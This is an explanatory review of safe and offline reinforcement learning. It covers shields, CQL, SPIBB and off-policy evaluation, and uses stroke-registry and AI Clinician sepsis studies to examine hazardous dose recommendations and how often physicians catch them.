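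RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases on small simulated tasks such as grid worlds and a simplified Pac-Man. These results are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they exclude earlier violations.

Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, which on its own learns a model but does not use it to check actions. Their version checks a proposed action by simulating it in the model, followed by the backup policy. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine with limited oxygen, it earned more reward than the other safe methods they tested and had a low rate of violations. Its safety still depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

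*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the safety limit to the whole policy instead of checking single actions. The algorithm draws many possible versions of the system's dynamics, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts only a policy that keeps expected cost under the limit in every version. If the versions for a car included braking of 3, 4.5 and 6 m/s², the policy would have to be safe at 3 m/s². Data from a dry road would rule out the low values, and the policy could then brake later. If it started to rain, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the proof holds only if the dynamics stay the same.

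The proof also requires that at least one version be close to the truth. Suppose a random version has a 10% chance of being close enough in each of six state variables. The chance of being close enough in all six is then one in a million, and it would take about 4.6 million versions to be 99% confident that at least one is. The paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice, including on a real robot. However many versions the method uses, the designer needs a bound on the initial model's error, and that model must be good enough to identify at least one policy that is safe under all the dynamics it allows. In a hospital, the existing protocol might serve as that policy, if it were safe for every plausible patient.

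### Can safety and performance be learned separately?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a shield need not reduce performance. Engineers have long suspected that it does, since it prevents the policy from trying some actions. The theorem applies to problems where the chance of ever reaching a failure state must be exactly zero. It assumes a *perfect filter*, which changes an action if and only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set.

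The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy achieves the same return with or without it. Any policy that runs through the filter behaves safely, so it cannot achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. The highest return in the filtered environment therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. A developer can build the filter once, train a policy behind it with an ordinary algorithm, and use the two together.

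Oh and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a simulated car, using SAC and five random seeds. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and checked that the car could still stop. With this filter, there were no violations during training, and the final policies got at least as much reward as unfiltered SAC and CPO. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of which states are safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than SAC or CPO.

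These tasks suit the theorem well. The walls and pillars never move, a stationary car is always safe, and the filter can try out each action in the simulator before the car takes it. The theorem itself needs four conditions:

- A perfect filter exists, which means that somebody has worked out the largest safe set.
- Every episode starts inside that set.
- The dynamics and the reward do not change over time.
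- The filter receives the full state of the system.

The performance claim also applies only to algorithms that would converge without the filter. There is no general proof that DQN and PPO converge, so for them the theorem guarantees safety but not the best return.

The last condition fails under partial observation. Suppose a parked van hides the pavement, and a child could step out 15 m ahead. On a dry road, with the same brakes and delay as before, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 39 km/h. The filter has to enforce that speed even when no child is there, so it blocks many actions that would have been safe. In principle, designers could restore the theorem by treating everything the car has observed so far as its state. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding policies for partially observed problems is hard and sometimes undecidable,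 which means no algorithm can solve every case. In practice, engineers use a filter that is stricter than necessary, so the policy is the best only among those the filter permits.

In a simple game where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child, Cano Córdoba found that delaying the shield's information by three steps reduced the robot's average score from 50.1 to 30.2. A shield also relies on the perception system to identify what is in front of the car. If that system classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the shield will let the car drive on.

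If other drivers can do anything, the safe set is empty, because even a car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind whatever its policy does. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual solution of proving a weaker property, such as "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. This guarantee is useful to a manufacturer, but passengers can still be hurt in those collisions.

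Drivers may also change their behaviour around an automated car, for example by cutting in more often once they learn that it always brakes. The filter would still prevent collisions if their behaviour stayed within the range its model allows, but the claim about performance would no longer hold, because the best policy depends on how often each behaviour occurs.

Patients with unknown physiology violate nearly all the conditions. Someone who arrives in intensive care with collapsing blood pressure may already be outside any safe set, and their response to a drug can change from day to day. Requiring a risk of exactly zero is also unrealistic. If random changes in blood pressure follow a normal distribution, no dose can rule out a rare, extreme change.

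A more cautious patient model can leave a safety filter with no dose it can permit. Suppose some patients need at least 10 units of a drug per hour to maintain their blood pressure, while others are injured by more than 8. If the filter must protect both groups and cannot distinguish them, it has to reject every dose. Insulin dosing presents the same problem because people vary in their sensitivity to insulin. The designer has to either accept some risk while the system learns how the patient responds or leave the decision to a doctor.

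## Does learning from recorded data make an algorithm safe?

Learning from records protects patients during training, but it does not make the resulting policy safe to use. The popular offline algorithms avoid actions that are rare in the records, whether or not those actions are harmful. Less common algorithms keep the existing policy unless the records show with high confidence that a new one is better, and medical records seldom contain enough evidence for that.

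Offline RL suits hospitals because they already hold charts for many thousands of patients. But offline training only postpones the risk, because on its first day of use the controller may recommend a dose that no doctor gave to a similar patient.

### Why untested actions can look best

Suppose doctors gave patients with failing kidneys only the three lowest of the five dose levels. The Q-function, a neural network, learns from these cases that the three doses are worth about 12, 13 and 12 points. It has no data on the two highest doses but still outputs a value for each, say 11 and 16. If the highest dose is really worth 5, the controller will choose the worst option because the network overestimates it the most. The error also spreads to other estimates, because Q-learning updates the value of the current action using the highest estimated value among the next actions.

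Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error* and gave three causes:

- **Absent data.** The records contain few or no examples of the action in that state.
- **Model bias.** The records contain a few examples, but their outcomes differ by chance from what usually happens.
- **Training mismatch.** Training concentrates on the situations that are common in the records, so values are less accurate in the situations that the new policy would bring about.

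Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated one-legged robot to show how badly an offline system can perform because it cannot correct such errors by trial and error. Two DDPG systems learned from the same data, but only one controlled the robot to collect that data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came entirely from a well-trained policy. The offline system soon began to choose actions that this policy never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

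*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar results on several Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

### Four ways to stay close to the records

**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)**, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, uses one network to learn which actions are likely in the records, and the Q-function chooses only among those. When there are only a few possible actions, BCQ excludes any that is too rare compared with the most common one. For example, if the cut-off is 0.3 and doctors gave the most common dose to half of similar patients, BCQ considers another dose only if at least 15% of those patients received it.

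Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple version of BCQ matches or outperforms the recorded policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but patients in the same recorded state can respond differently to the same treatment.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves every action available but lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective, so that the algorithm minimises

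α E[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ E[ (Q-learning error)² ]

a_rec is the action in the records, and α sets the penalty's strength. The logarithm is close to the highest value in that state, so minimising it mainly lowers whichever action looks best. In the kidney example, about 91% of this downward pressure is on the untested dose, whose estimated value is 16. The penalty also raises the values of recorded actions, but the Q-learning error keeps them near what the data show. Levine and colleagues call these values "anchored".

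A small α leaves some overestimates in place, while a large one makes the policy do little more than copy the doctors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common range of 1 to 10 and describes a version that adjusts α automatically.

**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It estimates how well the better recorded actions did in each state by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. At a typical setting of 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected.

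**Decision Transformer** treats choosing actions as sequence prediction, as a language model does with text. It learns to predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return (total reward) that followed. In use, the developer specifies a high return, and the model outputs the action that usually preceded a high return in the records. But some patients recover despite a bad dose, so the model may also imitate decisions that were merely lucky.

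### Common mistakes and rare treatments

These algorithms are cautious about unfamiliar actions and have no separate measure of harm. Kumar and colleagues' analysis makes this explicit for CQL. They proved that, in an idealised form, it maximises return minus a penalty for departing from the recorded policy. For a policy that always gives one dose, the size of that penalty in a given state is proportional to

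1/p − 1

where p is the proportion of similar patients to whom doctors gave that dose. If doctors gave it to 1% of them, the result is 99. If they gave it to 90%, the result is 0.11. The formula contains nothing about what the dose did to the patients, so a common mistake attracts almost no penalty, while a rare treatment that saves lives attracts a large one.

The reward can still steer the policy away from a common mistake. If most doctors give a dose that damages the kidneys, and the reward subtracts enough points for kidney damage, the dose's estimated value falls. The algorithm can then switch to a different dose if enough doctors used it. But if the damage appears only after patients leave hospital and the reward covers only their stay, the harmful dose is common in the data and appears successful.

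Kumar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the average return of a policy trained with CQL is at most a certain amount below that of the policy that produced the records, and that this amount shrinks as the records grow. Like TRPO's theorem, this guarantee covers only average return, so it does not limit injuries.

In the experiments, CQL learned much better than the other methods from data of mixed quality. On recordings that combined random and expert control of a simulated walking robot, it scored 91, while none of the five other methods scored above 3. Like the scores for the standard algorithms, these scores measured only return.

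CQL's penalty also stops working once training ends. If a patient is unlike any in the records, the trained policy outputs a dose without any warning. BCQ still excludes rare actions after training, but for an unfamiliar patient it has to extrapolate what the doctors would have done. None of the four algorithms has a fallback for this situation.

### Estimating a policy that nobody has used

Before a hospital adopts a new policy, it needs to know how well the policy would work. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from records of doctors' past decisions.

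*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Each patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

(probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (its probability under the doctors' policy)

and the estimate is the average of weight times return. If the doctors' probabilities are correct and they sometimes used every treatment that the new policy would use, the estimate is right on average.

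Matching patients quickly become rare as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and doctors chose that dose half the time. One patient in four would match over two decisions, but only one in 4.4 trillion would match over the 42 decisions of a week in intensive care. A hospital would probably have no matching patients, and if it had one, that patient's enormous weight would dominate the estimate.

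The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is each patient's weight. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample is about four patients, not 100.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids these weights. It trains a new Q-function for the finished policy, using the action that the policy would take next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. The new function's average value at the start of patients' stays is the estimate of the policy's performance. This is more reliable than using the Q-function that produced the policy, because training has already selected actions that the original function overestimates. But FQE still extrapolates when the policy recommends something doctors rarely did, and it assumes that the network can represent the true values.

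Neither method can correct for information missing from the chart, which can cause *confounding*. For example, if doctors gave a higher dose to patients who looked pale, and nobody recorded paleness, the dose will seem to cause the deaths of patients who were already sicker.

### Algorithms that keep the existing policy

*High-confidence policy improvement* makes such an evaluation part of the learning algorithm:

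1. Divide the patients' records into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate policy.
3. Use the other part to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with, for example, 95% confidence.
4. Adopt the candidate only if this bound is above the return of the existing policy. Otherwise, keep the existing policy.

The division matters because a policy trained to look good on one set of records will usually look too good on those same records.

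*Seldonian algorithms*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2017, extend this test to any harm the designer can measure. The designer might require 95% confidence that no more than 5% of patients will have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. If the algorithm cannot find a policy that passes, as can happen when the evidence is too weak, it reports that it has no solution, and the hospital continues with its current protocol.

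Such a test needs a lot of data even for a single decision. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for outcomes between 0 and 1, gives a margin of error of

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

for n patients, where δ is the permitted chance of error. If the true rate of dangerous drops is 4%, proving that it is below 5% with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 patients who received what the policy recommends. A bound designed for yes-or-no outcomes would need less than a tenth as many, but for a policy that makes 42 decisions per patient, even 1,000 such patients are out of reach.

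*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts from a known existing policy, the *baseline*, and decides separately for each state and action whether to depart from it. If an action appears too few times in a given state in the recorded data, the new policy takes it there exactly as often as the baseline does. The algorithm improves only the remaining choices.

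Suppose doctors give a certain type of patient the five dose levels with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and only the first three levels have enough records. SPIBB keeps the 15% and 5% for the two highest levels and moves the other 80% to the best of the first three. If the records contain almost no patients of this type, SPIBB copies the doctors' choices completely, a built-in fallback that CQL lacks.

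Copying the baseline can also preserve its mistakes. The controller still gives the highest dose 5% of the time, even if the few available records suggest it is harmful. Laroche and colleagues therefore tested a variant that may use a poorly recorded action less often than the baseline, but not more often. This variant loses the proof of safety, but in their experiments it usually performed better and was often safer.

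Averages can hide bad policies. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset on a 5 × 5 grid, trained each algorithm on it and repeated this 100,000 times. An ordinary algorithm beat the baseline on average but quite often learned a disastrous policy, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared in them only once or twice. The SPIBB variant still beat the baseline in its worst 1% of runs.

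### Why hospitals cannot easily use them

The proof for SPIBB requires an action to appear in a state at least

8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ )

times before the policy may change how often it takes that action. V is the largest possible return, ζ is the permitted loss relative to the baseline, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the dosing controller, take V = 20, a permitted loss of one point, γ = 0.95, 1,000 patient states, five doses and δ = 5%. The result is about 900 million records of each dose in each state. If all 19,711 stays in the sepsis dataset that Perera and colleagues used had lasted a week, they would contain about 830,000 decisions in total. SPIBB would therefore copy the doctors everywhere, which is no worse than current practice but brings no benefit.

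In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, thresholds of 10 or 20 records were usually enough. They also built a neural-network version, which improved on the baseline in a simulated helicopter task where ordinary DQN did much worse. But this version estimates how familiar a situation is instead of counting exact matches, and the proof covers only finite problems.

SPIBB also needs the baseline policy itself, and a hospital has no single written rule that describes how all its doctors choose doses. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for a baseline estimated from records, but again only for finite problems. High-confidence policy improvement can handle more complex states, but Laroche and colleagues note that its estimates vary widely and that the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

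"Safe" in these proofs usually means that the average return is not much lower than before. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) adds Seldonian safety constraints, which could cover injuries separately, but it too applies to finite problems.

### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Researchers therefore mostly use algorithms like CQL and rely on off-policy evaluation to show that the learned policy makes better decisions than doctors. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested how far such evidence can be trusted, using a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six drug combinations, mostly to prevent blood clots, soon after the stroke and again at discharge.

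Rhee first compared five families of algorithms on an earlier version of the cohort: CQL, BCQ, IQL, Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning, which imitates the doctors. None showed an improvement over the doctors, and IQL did worse. FQE was not available for Decision Transformer.

The main analysis used only CQL. The reward depended on patients' disability score three months after the stroke, measured on a seven-point scale and divided by six. Rhee then changed the reward in several ways and used FQE to estimate the gain over the doctors.

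| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability, with extra terms for death and good recovery | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 | 0.048 |
| The same, plus a penalty for getting worse within 72 hours | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with what a model predicted at admission | 0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Compared with prediction, plus the original 72-hour penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 | Not given |
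| Both disability and the 72-hour penalty compared with prediction | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 | 0.291 |

The second result is weaker evidence for the learned policy than it first appears. The gain was no longer statistically significant once Rhee removed the effect of patients' initial condition from the reward. With disability after one year as the outcome, the estimate fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The original result had passed a common check for confounding, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain the gain.

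Rhee's explanation is that the original reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. Sicker patients received different treatment and had worse outcomes, so part of the difference in outcomes wrongly appeared in the evaluation as an effect of treatment. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding".

The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. Subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's condition at admission should not change a policy's true gain, because it lowers the doctors' score and the policy's score by the same amount. The last two rewards in the table differ only by such a prediction, yet their estimates differ by 0.009, nearly as much as the largest apparent gain. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.279), so it may be noise. The adjusted rewards also left out the extra terms for death and good recovery, so they are less directly comparable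 with the first two. The safest conclusion is that the estimates are too unstable to show an improvement.

The values that CQL assigned to its own policy were even less reliable. Across about 450 training runs, direct estimates of this kind were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE. FQE's estimates can also be wrong, but the difference shows how much a result can depend on the evaluation method.

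Other results in the study suggest a small effect or none. In a simpler statistical comparison of patients with and without statins, which lower cholesterol, the same adjustment removed 75% of the apparent benefit. The remaining benefit was about a twentieth of a point on the disability scale, where one point is the smallest difference that matters clinically. None of the treatments significantly reduced the risk of another stroke. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, those given anticoagulants had slightly more repeat strokes, probably because they were sicker to begin with.

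This preprint has a single author, who works for a medical AI company, and it covers one registry of specialist hospitals. Doctors there already followed the guidelines closely, which left less room for improvement. The problem was also barely sequential, because 98% of the recorded patient features did not change between the two decisions. RL might have more to offer in intensive care, where patients' conditions change by the hour, but evaluating it would be harder because there are more decisions.

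### How little the stroke records could show

When Rhee calculated the importance weights for the first reward in the table, the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% margin of

√( ln 20 / (2 × 94) ) ≈ 0.13

on an outcome scaled from 0 to 1. This is more than 12 times the largest gain from the main analysis. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 15,000 effective patients, which at the same rate means a registry of about 7 million.

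This calculation is rough, and Hoeffding's inequality tends to give a wider margin than necessary. Using the actual spread of disability scores instead gives a margin of about 0.05, which is still five times the claimed gain. But some patients' weights were as high as 980 trillion, so a rigorous bound would be much wider. A high-confidence algorithm would almost certainly have kept the doctors' policy.

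FQE's intervals are far narrower because they show only how much the estimate varied when Rhee repeated the training on different portions of the same data. An error common to all the repetitions, such as confounding, does not widen the intervals.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned about these problems in guidelines for RL in healthcare in 2019. They advised researchers to check whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced doctors' decisions, and how many patients effectively support an estimate. Rhee turns such advice into a six-step checklist:

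1. Report FQE, and do not rely on direct value estimates that are at least twice as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Test how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result.
4. Remove the effect of patients' initial condition from the reward.
5. Confirm the result with a method that does not use RL.
6. Check whether it holds across subgroups.

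Rhee applied the checklist to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician for sepsis, and found that none reported fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Nobody has yet validated the checklist on other data, and its thresholds come partly from this one registry.

### Testing in simulated patients

A simulator avoids the evaluation problem because researchers can run the new policy and observe what happens. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) presents DTR-Bench, which simulates chemotherapy, combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy, sepsis treatment and blood-sugar control. It can add noisy measurements, missing data and differences in how patients respond to drugs. Common RL algorithms performed inconsistently under these variations, so a good result on one set of simulated patients may not carry over to another, let alone to real patients.

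Luo also recommends comparing RL with simple rules and ordinary prediction models. If a rule such as "always give the lowest dose" scores well in an off-policy evaluation, the evaluation is probably flawed.

### Rules outside the policy

After offline training, the stroke policy still broke basic clinical rules, with a violation rate of 6%. Rhee added a mask that blocked treatments forbidden by guidelines, such as giving drugs that prevent clotting to patients with very few platelets. The mask corrected every violation before it became a recommendation. If it blocked every option, the system used a conservative treatment.

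The mask could enforce only rules for which the registry had data. Rhee's rules for liver disease and drug allergies never took effect because the registry recorded neither. In a hospital, a doctor or pharmacist would have to notice a patient's allergy.

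## What catches an unsafe recommendation in intensive care?

The main safeguard is the doctor who reads the recommendation. In a realistic simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. The AI Clinician, the best-known RL system for intensive care, recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, and its original method has no rule against dangerous doses. Its developers later penalised four kinds of hazardous dose, but the retrained policy made only 6% fewer hazardous recommendations.

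### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Sepsis can make blood pressure drop dangerously. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid can also damage them, and doctors disagree about the right balance. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied RL to hospital records to look for a better balance.

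The system learned from 17,083 patients in Boston, according to Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the method in these steps:

1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour periods and collect 48 variables for each, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
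2. Group similar periods into 750 clusters. Each cluster is a state.
3. Divide fluid doses into five bands, one for no fluid and four for increasing amounts. Do the same for vasopressors, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and ignore any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
5. Give 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days, and subtract 100 if not. There are no other rewards.
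6. Calculate the policy with the highest expected return in this model.

The developers rewarded only survival because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can make survival less likely. As a result, each stay provides only one reward signal.

The data are also sparse. The average stay lasted about 14 periods, so the records contain roughly 246,000 decisions, or about 13 for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action. Rare combinations have far fewer. In the records that Drudi and colleagues used, doctors gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time.

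### A limit on rarity, not on harm

The method restricts only doses that doctors rarely gave. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had designed the system for patient safety by limiting it to decisions that doctors made relatively often. Doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

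A minimum of five records is weak protection. If a dose killed one patient in five, the first five patients would still have a 33% chance of all surviving. A dose that doctors give often can also be harmful, as with the common mistakes that CQL leaves almost unpenalised.

The system also recommends a dose for every patient. It assigns each new patient to the nearest of the 750 clusters, however distant, and outputs that cluster's dose without a warning. It has no separate penalty for harm and no built-in fallback.

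*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) identifies two further risks. The policy could recommend a sudden change in a vasopressor dose, which goes against usual practice, because it ignores earlier states. It could also recommend more fluid for a visibly waterlogged patient, because electronic records miss some of the fluid that patients lose, but a doctor at the bedside would notice the swelling.

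### The 2018 survival claim

Mortality was lower among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have recommended, according to Best Practice AI's *Researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions*. The comparison used past records from a large validation group, and none of the doctors had seen the system's recommendations. Confounding could explain the difference if the sickest patients needed unusual doses.

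Later papers have sometimes stated the result too strongly. Drudi and colleagues write that the policy succeeded in reducing 90-day mortality, although it had not been used to treat anyone. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system's advice, cites an estimate that such models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the evaluation, finding that a policy of never giving any drug scored higher than the doctors in most of their runs. They also argued that four-hour periods are too long for a patient whose blood pressure is falling, and that the system should aim to prevent low pressure directly.

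Komorowski and colleagues replied that importance sampling evaluates a no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, and these patients are the healthiest. They argued that this could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, because its policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They also noted that Jeter and colleagues built a different model from only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments.

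The reply explains the no-drug result but also concedes that the evaluation can give a high score to a policy that would kill people. Drudi and colleagues later replicated the original method more closely and found the same pattern. They trained and scored each type of policy 250 times and reported the highest score.

| Policy | Highest score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| The doctors' | 53.3 |
| Random doses | 82.6 |
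| Rebuilt AI Clinician | 90.4 |
| No drugs for anyone | 92.9 |

Drudi and colleagues convert a score of 90 to a mortality of 8.55% and a score of 96 to 3.62%. By that conversion, withholding all treatment would save most of the patients who died under their doctors' care, which is absurd. Taking the highest of 250 noisy scores makes the problem worse because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. The AI Clinician's policy may still be good, but this method cannot show that it is.

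Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to use as a medical device.

### Testing the policy against four hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of the system's developers, later tested the system for specific dangers in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The table shows how often doctors' recorded decisions met each definition. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

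| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous dose | Doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Excess vasopressor | Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Untreated fluid shortage | Mean blood pressure of 55 mmHg or less, central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
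| Excess fluid | Normal blood pressure, central venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | More than 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors for every hazard except untreated fluid shortage, where the difference could have been due to chance. The total was only slightly lower, at 20,079 compared with the doctors' 21,489. (The table's rows add up to 1,000 more than the doctors' total, presumably because one decision can meet two definitions.)

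Not all of the doctors' decisions were mistakes. Patients whose low pressure went untreated tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have judged it safe to wait. Some patients near the end of life were included despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed unusually high pressure, for example after bleeding around the brain.

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision and retrained the policy. They found by trial and error that it took 30 points to change the policy's behaviour. Hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, which is 12% below the doctors' total but only 6% below the original policy's.

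Survival and death differ by 200 points, so the 30-point penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The policy will still recommend a hazardous dose if the model estimates that it improves survival by more than that. The clusters may also be too coarse, because the policy must give every patient in a cluster the same dose, and one cluster can contain patients with blood pressures of 52 and 58.

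A mask like the one in the stroke study could have blocked every remaining case, because each hazard depends only on the proposed dose and readings in the chart. But a strict rule would force treatment on patients whose doctors had a good reason to withhold it. The system could instead make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor, but Festor and colleagues did not test this.

They concluded that retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance, because the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, and the doctors' was 0. But the maximum is 100, so a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives. The hazard counts are better evidence than these estimates because they come directly from comparing doses with readings. However, they do not show whether patients would have done better, and they leave out other dangers, such as giving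 extra fluid to people with heart failure.

### From a list of hazards to a safety case

Engineers in other high-risk industries collect such evidence in a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Festor and colleagues followed a general procedure for machine learning called AMLAS. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it for RL as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages:

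1. Describe the system and where it will operate, and decide which safety requirements the RL component must meet.
2. Translate these into requirements that engineers can build and test.
3. Write plans for training and testing. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see.
4. Train the policy and record every design choice, including the reward.
5. Let the separate team verify the policy, especially in dangerous situations.
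6. Test it inside the complete system and log its errors.

A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. Imrie and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated delivery vehicle controlled by DDPG. The vehicle had to reach its goal at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide on no more than 10% of trips. It passed the developers' tests and the verification team's random ones, but failed when the verification team started it close to an obstacle, reaching the goal only 57.6% of the time and spending an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones.

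Imrie and colleagues set the unsafe-zone limit for each trip but checked it using an average, so the developers' average of 15.9 steps could include many trips well over 20.

Testing the AI Clinician on patients whose blood pressure is already dangerously low would be the equivalent of starting near the obstacle. The 2022 hazard study did this with past records but did not cover the sixth stage, in which doctors and nurses become part of the system being tested.

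### How many unsafe doses doctors stop

Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in relying on the doctor to catch unsafe recommendations. The system adds little if doctors work out the right treatment themselves each time, but they cannot catch its mistakes if they accept its advice without doing so.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how 38 intensive care physicians behaved in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. They then decided whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

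The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 63 of 76. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. The remaining 8%, about six unsafe doses, would have gone ahead with no further check.

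Access to a senior colleague appears to be the most useful protection. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before physicians saw any advice to 57% after an unsafe recommendation. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), and the two groups stopped or escalated similar proportions of unsafe doses. This protection depends on someone senior being available, including at night.

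Colleagues can also talk a physician out of stopping an unsafe dose. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind about the recommendation. Two junior physicians who had intended to stop an unsafe dose agreed to let it go ahead.

These results probably overstate how well doctors would do on a real ward. The doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. If a system had given good advice for months, its users might check it less carefully.

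### Explanations add little

Developers often suggest that systems explain their recommendations so that doctors can spot bad ones. In the simulation, the screen showed four kinds of explanation, including which patient data had influenced the recommendation and how following it would change predicted mortality. Eye-tracking data from 19 physicians showed that when the advice was unsafe, they looked at the AI screen 37% more often, but they did not look at the explanations more often. They also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often.

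Nagendran and colleagues had found something similar using real recommendations from the AI Clinician. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses that other doctors had given, some with the AI's recommendation and some with the recommendation plus an explanation.

| Information shown | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
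|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL an hour (not significant) | 0.04 µg/kg/min (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 mL an hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
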